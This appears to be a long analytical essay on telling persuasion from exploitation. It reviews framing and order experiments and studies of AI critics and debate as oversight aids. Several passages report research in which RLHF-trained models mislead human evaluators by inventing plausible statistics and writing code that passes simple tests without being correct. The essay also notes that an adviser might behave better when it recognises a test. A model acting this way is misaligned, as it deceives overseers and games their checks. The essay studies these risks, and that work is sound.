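Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of the model's answers, train a second program to predict those ratings, and adjust the model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes models more convincing without making them more correct. This experiment is the closest to the criterion because it compares people's judgments of a model's answers before and after training selected for approval.

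They trained small models, of about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks with known answers. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told them whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the team tried two rating predictors, one specific to the task and one trained on general preferences from a public website. For programming, the team had too few ratings, so it rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because the students relied mostly on a few simple tests of their own.

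Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two reading set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues then counted how often people accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
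| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People spent at least as much effort on the later answers. After training, the reading model invented statistics that sounded more plausible and kept its arguments consistent, whereas before it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the students' own tests. When the team rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. That comparison is the most relevant to the criterion because the main change was what the process selected for.

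Later work has put these findings in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs, which they think made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for the model to score well without doing the task. They fixed the bugs and reran one of the experiments, and found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments, which they didn't rerun, are in doubt but not refuted. They say they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Citing the percentages as a measure of what ordinary training does would be unwise, particularly for the much larger models that developers have trained since. Even without the bugs, Wen and colleagues could have told misleading answers from merely convincing ones only because every question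 had a known answer.

### Does it matter where an argument came from?

Logic textbooks call it a genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of its origin. If a swindler produces two prime numbers whose product is RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are unknown, anyone can multiply them and see that he is right. Even if he chose them purely to persuade people, it would be perverse to call his proof adversarial, because his motives don't affect whether it is correct.

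The objection is decisive when the judge can check everything that matters, but weaker when she has to trust what she can't see. The councillor can confirm that each of the adviser's patient records is genuine, but not whether the adviser left others out. The records support the hospital only if they are representative, so how the adviser chose them is part of the evidence. Using the likelihood ratio in this way is not a fallacy, because she concludes only that the records are weaker evidence than they seemed, not that the hospital is a bad plan.

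Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes. He argues that someone who is angry at a contrary argument probably already knows the subject, including the best points on her own side. The filter therefore gives her no reason to expect more facts in her favour, and the blue stamp is still evidence. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side, has much more reason to worry. Most courts deal with filtering by hearing from two biased advocates. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but less reliable for questions with many sides.

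An adviser also can't rebut the charge by pointing out that everyone has to select. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them, have used that argument. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers and uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him for choosing whom to bump and when.

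### The teacher's aim

A good teacher also selects for what people end up believing. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers a rule under which an AI would supply information without caring what its listeners decide or want. He likes much about the idea but rejects it. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to us, and he doubts that an AI could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether anyone understood. He would prefer something like a "disagreeable nerd" that notices where people are confused and keeps looking for better ways to correct them. Such an AI optimises what people believe, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, it also influences what they want.

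One answer is that a teacher and a salesman have different targets. A salesman wants the buyer to believe H, while a teacher wants the pupil to believe H if it is true and disbelieve it if it is false. She would have taught something else if H were false, so her decision to teach H has a likelihood ratio well above 1, as long as she is usually right. Their methods should also differ. A teacher who tries ten explanations and keeps the one that makes pupils nod has selected for assent. If she keeps the one that helps pupils solve new problems or catch her in a deliberate mistake, she has selected for something closer to understanding.

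With this answer, the definition no longer counts ordinary teaching as adversarial, but the answer doesn't fully meet Byrnes's objection. A teacher's lessons follow what she thinks is true, and a sincere teacher with false beliefs will choose explanations just as carefully. The answer also works only if H is true or false independently of what anyone comes to feel about it. An adviser convinced that surgery matters more than a familiar nurse might sincerely say that it wants the councillor to value surgery more only if surgery really is more valuable. Neither of them could observe anything that would distinguish that aim from simply wanting her to agree.

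### Finding out how something was selected

The definition depends on how an argument was selected, which is often harder to examine than the argument itself. A company could disclose what its training rewarded, which would reveal the kind of incentive that Carroll and colleagues look for in causal diagrams. But a reward for approval doesn't show whether the process selected for merit, because people often approve of good arguments. In the best-of-100 example, the process selected only on approval, yet merit still made up half of the winning score. Barristers, scientists and friends all choose their words partly for effect, so whether an argument was selected "for assent and not for merit" is nearly always a matter of degree.

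Looking inside the system may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity to classify what the network is doing. A similar method had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on models that had undergone ordinary RLHF. The doubts about the training apply to this result too, but it is a reason not to assume that a system must represent its answers as deceptive in order to deceive.

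Tests of behaviour are more promising. The council could give the adviser invented figures that favour the clinics and see whether its advice changes, or ask it to argue for each plan in turn and compare how convincing the two cases are. If it defends the hospital equally well whatever the figures are, the likelihood ratio of its argument is near 1, and the councillor should give little weight to how persuasive it is. She can judge this without reading its code or guessing its motives. However, an adviser that recognised the test could behave better during it, and the council can't use invented figures to find out whether the adviser's treatment of values follows anything other than its own preference.

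Some selection leaves no record. A slogan about village nurses may have spread because people enjoyed repeating it, while a hundred duller, more accurate ones were forgotten, without anyone choosing it for its effect. The councillor may also have selected the argument herself. If she consulted ten advisers and remembered the argument that convinced her, she brought the council the best of ten by her own judgment, even if every adviser was only trying to inform her.

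## Experiments on wording, order and the state of the judge

Even when nobody can discover why an adviser picked an argument, the council can present the same argument differently and see whether the verdict changes. Write J(c, d) for the verdict a judge gives when she meets the content c in the presentation d. If

J(c, d₁) ≠ J(c, d₂)

and the judge agrees that the difference between d₁ and d₂ shouldn't affect her verdict, the merits of c can't explain the change, because they are the same in both cases. Something else decided at least one of the two verdicts.

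This condition is close to the definition for classifiers. The judge's agreement that the change is irrelevant replaces the limit ε on how much the input may change, and her other verdict replaces the true label y. The experimenters knew which answer was wrong for the altered photograph of a vase, but here a changed verdict shows only that something is wrong, not which verdict to discard.

### Choosing under more than one frame

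Economists who try to infer what is good for people from what they choose have to deal with choices that depend on presentation. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The frame d, which they call an ancillary condition, is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person would ignore, such as the order of a list. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

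y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have x.

Suppose a councillor is considering three plans: a hospital, the clinics as they are, and the clinics with a surgeon who visits every week. One report counts the lives each plan would save, and another gives the same figures as deaths. She makes these choices:

| Plans available | Report counts lives saved | Report counts deaths |
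|---|---|---|
| Hospital, clinics | Clinics | Hospital |
| Clinics with surgeon, clinics | Clinics with surgeon | Clinics with surgeon |
| Hospital, clinics with surgeon | Clinics with surgeon | Hospital |
| All three | Clinics with surgeon | Hospital |

She never leaves the clinics as they are when she could add the surgeon, so she unambiguously chooses the surgeon over no change. Her choices about the hospital conflict, because she prefers it to both other plans under one report and to neither under the other. The council can conclude that she wants something better than the present clinics, but not that she wants a hospital.

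As long as a person would choose something from every set of options, P* has no cycles, however erratic her choices are. If x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and x₃ P* x₁, she could not choose any of the three when offered all of them, because she never takes each one when a particular one of the others is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can make more comparisons than P* without contradicting one of her choices.

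To decide what counts as a frame, they suggest asking what would change if someone else made a person's choice for her. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so its colour is part of the option, while the time of day when she decided is part of the frame. By this rule, the councillor's tiredness and the vividness of a story about a death are also part of the frame, but the distance to the nearest nurse is not.

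That offers a way to avoid the dispute over whether good reflection should be calm or vivid. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, and others would trust the later one because only then does she appreciate the reward. Bernheim and Rangel keep both choices and accept that the two conflict. The council could likewise decline to rank calm and vivid reflection, but it would then get no answer whenever they disagree.

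They also allow an analyst to exclude some situations, for instance those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". This is sensible for economists who have an independent way of identifying manipulation, but it can't be part of a definition of an exploit, because someone would have to recognise the exploit before applying the definition.

### Whether a true preference lies behind the frames

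Many behavioural economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes there is a perfectly rational chooser inside each person and that ordinary psychology distorts this chooser's preferences. They see no reason to believe that such a chooser exists.

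One of their examples is a coffee mug experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. Some students received a mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told that one already owns a mug seems a poor reason for valuing it twice as highly, but that doesn't establish either price as correct.

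Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They ask whether he would ignore the display if he had perfect information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. He would if the reasons favoured one food. But he might know everything about the pleasure of cake and the benefits of fruit and still find that neither is better overall, and then he would break no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent one. If rationality required him to have a fixed preference, he would have to invent one, and nobody could discover it by studying the ordinary Joe.

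The objection does not apply to every inconsistency. Infante and colleagues accept that customers who choose a more expensive electricity tariff than they need are making a mistake, because the supply is identical and so the cheaper tariff is better. The objection also does not apply to the councillor's beliefs about death rates, but her choice between better surgery and a familiar nurse is more like Joe's.

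In reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above* uses structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, to defend reconstructing preferences. This defense doesn't assume an inner chooser. But a student could make her attitudes to the mug fit together by settling on either price, so coherence alone doesn't identify the preference that the wording distorted.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, found such an inconsistency in himself. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own axioms. He rewrote all four options as prizes on 100 numbered lottery tickets and saw that the two options in each pair differed only on tickets 1 to 11, which carried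 the same prizes in both pairs. He concluded that his second preference was an error and reversed it. This is a good example of a judge using an irrelevant change to examine himself, although the lottery tickets were also a frame, and someone who rejected his axioms could have kept both preferences.

### The disease problem

The best-known experiment on wording is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described by deaths instead. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there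 was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

When the wording mentioned lives saved, 72% of the students chose the certain result, compared with 22% when it mentioned deaths. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual changing their mind. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of the students (72 minus 22) would have chosen differently under the other wording. Nobody can tell which students those were, or which programme they should have chosen.

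Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems does reveal the mistake. They asked 150 people to make two choices. In the first, 84% took a certain gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750. Together, the popular choices give people a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular choices give them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. The researchers could identify the error because everyone prefers more money to less. They had no comparable standard for choosing between certain and uncertain rescues.

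In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the disease problem and other well-known experiments in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). The framing effect appeared consistently, though it was smaller than in 1981. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a page in FORRT's database of replications, lists four successful ones, including a 2021 study that found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

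The psychologist David Mandel questioned whether the two versions mean the same thing. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain programme would then be better in the first version than in the second, and choosing it only in the first would be reasonable. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the experiment with more precise wording and found that the effect survived. Mandel's objection probably doesn't explain the disease problem, but it is the right kind of objection, because the test depends on the two versions meaning the same thing to the reader. Wording can also convey what the speaker thinks. A patient may reasonably guess that a surgeon who talks about survivors is recommending the operation.

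### The order of the cases

Order can affect moral and political opinions as well as gambles. In a 1950 study, which Klein and colleagues also replicated, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Although the order of the questions is not itself a reason to admit or exclude anyone, the first question may have reminded people of fairness. Someone who overlooked fairness when the questions came in the other order might say she had answered too quickly that time. In that case, the change of verdict shows that one presentation left out a reason, not that the other tricked her.

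In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) tested whether experts in moral argument are less affected by the order in which they read cases. They gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, someone saves five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a man into its path. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly after reading about the push. The effects of order were about as large for the philosophers as for the others. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for Rawls's procedure of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit, because if the order influences both, they can fit together and still reflect it.

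Schwitzgebel and Cushman returned to the question in 2015, in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, and added a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This reduced neither the wording effects nor the order effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issue, or a stable opinion before the experiment, were just as susceptible. The result suggests that the councillor's experience, and her confidence that her view is settled, are poor evidence that the adviser's choice of order made no difference. It doesn't show that reflection is useless, because a short delay in an online survey is much less than a week of careful thought.

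### Hungry judges

A judge's physical state can also affect what she wants. Infante and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose soon after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and the researchers varied the delivery time separately. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, even though their hunger when they chose did not indicate how hungry they would be in a week.

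Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso made a similar claim about courts in a much more famous study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011). They examined more than 1,100 rulings by eight Israeli judges who headed parole boards. The judges took two food breaks a day, which divided their work into three sessions. The share of rulings in prisoners' favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

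The study could test for an effect of timing without establishing which prisoners deserved parole. If strong and weak cases had been equally common throughout each session, the merits could not have produced the fall in favourable rulings. But the researchers did not control the order of the cases. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last, just before a break, and that such prisoners succeed less often. Danziger's team answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will have mostly refusals at the end of the session, even if hunger affects no ruling. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect.

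The parole study is therefore weak evidence that hunger decides cases, and certainly not evidence of a fall from 65% to zero. The snack experiment is more convincing because the researchers set the times themselves. Klein and colleagues could not replicate two other findings about small influences on judgment: that photographs containing the American flag made Americans more conservative, and that a faint picture of banknotes made people more willing to defend the social system.

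### A program trained to steer people

In these experiments, people designed the change in presentation. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead trained a program, the adversary, to find changes that would steer people's choices. They first trained a neural network to predict human choices from records of people doing a task. They then trained the adversary against this network until it could push the predicted choices towards a target, and finally tested it on real people.

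In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a small reward. The adversary controlled the timing of the rewards but had to assign exactly 25 to each square. It put rewards on the target square when a person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm worked much less well on a model that imitated human players, which chose the target only about 58% of the time, so the successful tactics were partly specific to people.

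The participants may have judged their evidence quite well. They saw only the rewards they earned, and in that sample the target did look better. Like the judge who trusts a prosecutor's biased investigation, they did not know how someone had selected the evidence they saw.

Another task comes closer to the invariance test. Participants had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. Participants made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Everyone can agree that order is irrelevant to the correct response, but the effect is small, and the task has a ground truth.

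In the third task, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. One adversary, designed to earn as much as possible, began with generous repayments and then cut them, paying nothing in the last round. Another, designed to equalize the two players' total earnings, also built up people's trust but left a smaller gap than random repayments did. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to build both adversaries, so evidence that a program can reliably steer someone doesn't show that it is exploiting that person for its own gain.

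In a more recent experiment, reported in *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people answers from an AI system, some of them wrong, and varied the kind of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout in the written explanations. Participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with ordinary ones. Explanations that resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, best preserved trust in wrong answers, while styles that didn't suit the subject sharply reduced trust. The effect was larger in medicine and business than in mathematics and law.

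The answers stayed the same while the explanations varied, so tone and layout look like irrelevant changes. Citations are harder to classify, because a real citation is a reason to believe something, and a participant who couldn't check an invented one could reasonably give it some weight. Fan and colleagues knew when trust was misplaced because their questions had correct answers. For a question about values, they could have measured how much trust varied with style, but not whether people trusted the wrong view.

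### Close decisions and constant pressure

A simple model explains two of the test's limits. Let m be the balance of reasons as the judge weighs them, positive if they favour the hospital and negative if they favour the clinics. Suppose one presentation pushes her towards the hospital by an amount w and another pushes her towards the clinics by the same amount. She supports the hospital if the total is above zero. The total is m + w under the first presentation and m − w under the second, so her verdict changes whenever m lies between −w and w.

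If w is 2, a judge with m = 1 will change her mind and a judge with m = 5 won't. The first judge may have thought just as carefully as the second and found the plans almost equal. Her unstable verdict then reflects honest uncertainty, like Joe's choice between cake and fruit. People also change their answers when asked the same question twice in the same words, and, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue about people who rate AI answers, some have no settled opinion to begin with. An experimenter therefore has to compare the changes in answers between two wordings with the changes when one wording is shown twice.

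Now suppose that m is −1, so her reasons slightly favour the clinics, and that the adviser flatters her in every presentation, which adds 5 in favour of the hospital. Her totals are 6 and 2, and she supports the hospital both times. Without the flattery they would have been 1 and −3, and her verdict would have differed between the two presentations. The flattery has made a verdict that her own reasons don't support look more reliable. The experimenter would have to remove the flattery to detect its effect, and would therefore have to suspect it already. An adviser whose makers reward it for passing the test would also have an incentive to find pressure that works under every wording.

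The test can also flag a surprising truth. Someone may accept the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle after one explanation and reject it after another that gives the same steps in a different order. The order doesn't affect whether the answer is right, but there was nothing wrong with the explanation that convinced them, which got the point across when the other didn't.

Finally, people have to agree on which changes are irrelevant before they can use the test. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment from 1936 in which people agreed more with the remark that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing when they thought Thomas Jefferson had said it than when they thought Vladimir Lenin had. One reader will say that the remark is equally true whoever makes it, while another will say that the two men would have meant different things by "rebellion".

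### Repeating the councillor's hour

The council can't repeat the hour with the councillor, because she remembers it. She might also defend her first answer just to be consistent, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. But the council could edit the transcript into several versions and assign them at random to residents who haven't followed the debate. The case for the clinics could come first in one version and last, after an hour of reading, in another. Some versions could present the death rates as lives saved and others as lives lost.

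Suppose that 70 of 100 residents support the hospital when the case for the clinics comes last, and 45 of another 100 do when it comes first. If the groups are alike, at least 25% of such readers would give a different verdict in the other order. With groups of this size, chance can easily produce a gap of 10 points, so a small difference would be weak evidence that order matters. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, recommend testing several versions of the material, because the size of an effect can depend on the example used. The council would therefore need to test more than one rewording before drawing any conclusion about wording in general.

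Residents would probably reach similar verdicts in either order if the adviser had relied on patients' records, but probably not if it had relied on exhausting its listener before mentioning the clinics. Supporters of both plans could accept the result, because neither side thinks a councillor's tiredness is a reason to build a hospital. But the result might not apply to the councillor, who might have more stamina than the residents or care more about surgery.

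The council would find it harder to agree on a version without the story of the woman who died. Some councillors would say the story adds only emotion to the figures, so removing it is an irrelevant change. Others would say it conveys what each death means to a family, which the figures leave out. If removing the story changed the residents' verdicts, the first group would take this as proof of an exploit, and the second as proof that the story had taught people something.

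Even a clear result about order would not show whether the adviser kept the clinics until the end because a tired listener is easier to persuade. It had to present one of the two cases last, and an honest adviser could have chosen the same order without thinking about it. To find out, the council would have to look at how the adviser had treated other people, or at what its training had rewarded.

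## Experiments in which critics help people judge arguments

The council could also ask a critic to answer the adviser's case and see whether the councillor changes her mind. The definition based on critics assumes that a judge will recognise a flaw once an able critic has pointed it out. Since 2022, researchers have tested this assumption on people and on language models acting as judges. Results for one may not hold for the other, because models and people may make different mistakes.

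### Flaws that researchers planted

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. They then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary of a long passage. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more faults.

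The longer lists could have come from people accepting bad criticisms. The team could not tell from the totals alone whether people were making valid criticisms of poor summaries or misleading criticisms of good ones. They therefore had writers produce some summaries with a well-hidden, planted flaw and record what it was. People working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and people with the model's help found it 45% of the time. The same writers judged the rest of the criticisms and accepted 71% of those from people with help and 73% of those from people without it.

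This is good evidence that a critic can show people faults they would have missed without persuading them of many false ones. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The models also seemed able to recognise some bad summaries but not explain what was wrong with them, and this gap did not clearly close in larger models. A critic with that limitation could warn the councillor about an argument but couldn't give her a reason she could check.

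### Debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Experienced writers argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, supporting each with quotations from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little to read it. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations brought no clear improvement.

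The opposing arguments in that experiment did not reply to each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They chose the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per question. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% after also reading both rounds of arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

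Two later experiments, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, were more favourable to debate. They used the same collection of stories but hid the text from the judges, who relied on what the debaters quoted. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias*, both teams compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Judges in both experiments were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

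The results disagree partly because the experiments used different baselines. When a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time, so consultancy is a weak baseline. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, the judges who saw no arguments still saw quotations selected for both answers, which is a much stronger baseline.

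When judges can't see the text, debaters can also help by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters finding evidence rather than testing each other's reasoning. A critic could help the councillor in the same way by showing her a budget she hasn't seen. If she already knows everything relevant and is unsure how to weigh it, a critic can't help her by supplying new evidence.

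The debaters' skill also matters, but its effect depends on whether they have an opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, who argue unopposed, and were less accurate as a result. They report that stronger debaters had the opposite effect, making judges more accurate. Poor writing doesn't obviously explain the earlier null results, since reviewers gave Parrish and colleagues' arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10 and rated those for the correct answers higher.

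### Language models as judges

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate the effect of replying to an opponent from the effect of hearing both sides. Depending on the condition, a language model judge saw one consultant's case, two consultants' cases for opposite answers, or a debate.

| What the model judge saw | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions |
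|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two opposing consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both kinds of question. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of that gain on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones. In a further test, the judge was equally accurate after one round of debate and after two, which suggests that the short length of the 2022 debates was not the main reason they failed.

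In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the experiments with hidden stories. They also tried a more realistic baseline, in which the consultant argues for the answer it favours, and debate had no consistent advantage over it overall. Debate made the judge more accurate when the stronger model's answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

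Elasky and colleagues investigated when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tested five pairings of strong and weak models. The critic improved the judge's score in three of them, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

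In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving the criticism, which it treated as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, their result suggests a weakness in the critic criterion, because a judge who defers to the critic will reverse her verdict whether or not the argument has a flaw.

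### An adviser that is usually right

Most real advisers are right more than half the time, and people usually know an adviser's answer before they check it. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with human judges under these conditions. In the first, 192 people answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a language model that they knew was right most of the time, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

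After the conversation, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's own answers. The planned tests found no overall benefit from reading both arguments, but an unplanned comparison found that people who read both were more accurate when the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found much the same with model judges.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. The critic may have been too weak, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would help a layperson's research.

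Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they researched the question, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but GPT-4 may also have made its mistakes on questions where an online search would mislead anyone. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer also scored 73%, so seeing the answer first did not clearly make people less accurate.

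The result is a reason to be careful about using independent research to test an exploit. A councillor who checks the adviser's figures after it has convinced her may find that a few are correct and become more certain of the whole case.

### Judges with strong opinions

People usually have opinions about a controversy before they hear it debated. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones, that experts had checked against journal articles. In 448 sessions, two AI systems debated the claim over three rounds. In another 448, a single AI consultant argued for a position that was correct about half the time.

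Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with a consultant. Sceptics became more accurate with both methods, and debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant for them.

The consultancy sessions also show that one-sided arguments can lead judges away from the right answer. Consultants changed the minds of judges who initially disagreed with them in 74.7% of sessions when the consultant was right and 50.7% when the consultant was wrong. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so changing a judge's mind was only weak evidence that the consultant was right.

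Debate protected correct beliefs much better than it corrected firm mistakes. Among people who were right and confident at the start, 13.1% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. Among those who were wrong and confident, 33.3% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters when the truth is surprising, because a critic who stops the councillor from accepting a bad argument may also help her resist a good one that contradicts what she firmly believes.

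### Debaters who use rhetoric

Theory suggests that an honest debater can defeat a rhetorical trick by pointing it out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether having an opponent is enough protection against such tricks. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

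The rewriting moved people 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show which tactics worked. It was also less fair to the opponent than a real debate, because the team left the opponent's speeches unchanged. An opponent able to reply could have pointed out the fallacy or explained the jargon.

The 88 participants who correctly identified which side used the tactic sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the tactic may have helped them discount it. But they were asked which side used it after they had chosen a suspect, so some may have looked for faults in the side they had already rejected.

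Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. The gap could therefore partly reflect which stories were harder, so it is weaker evidence about order than the experiments in which people read the same cases in different orders.

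### A third party who advises the judge

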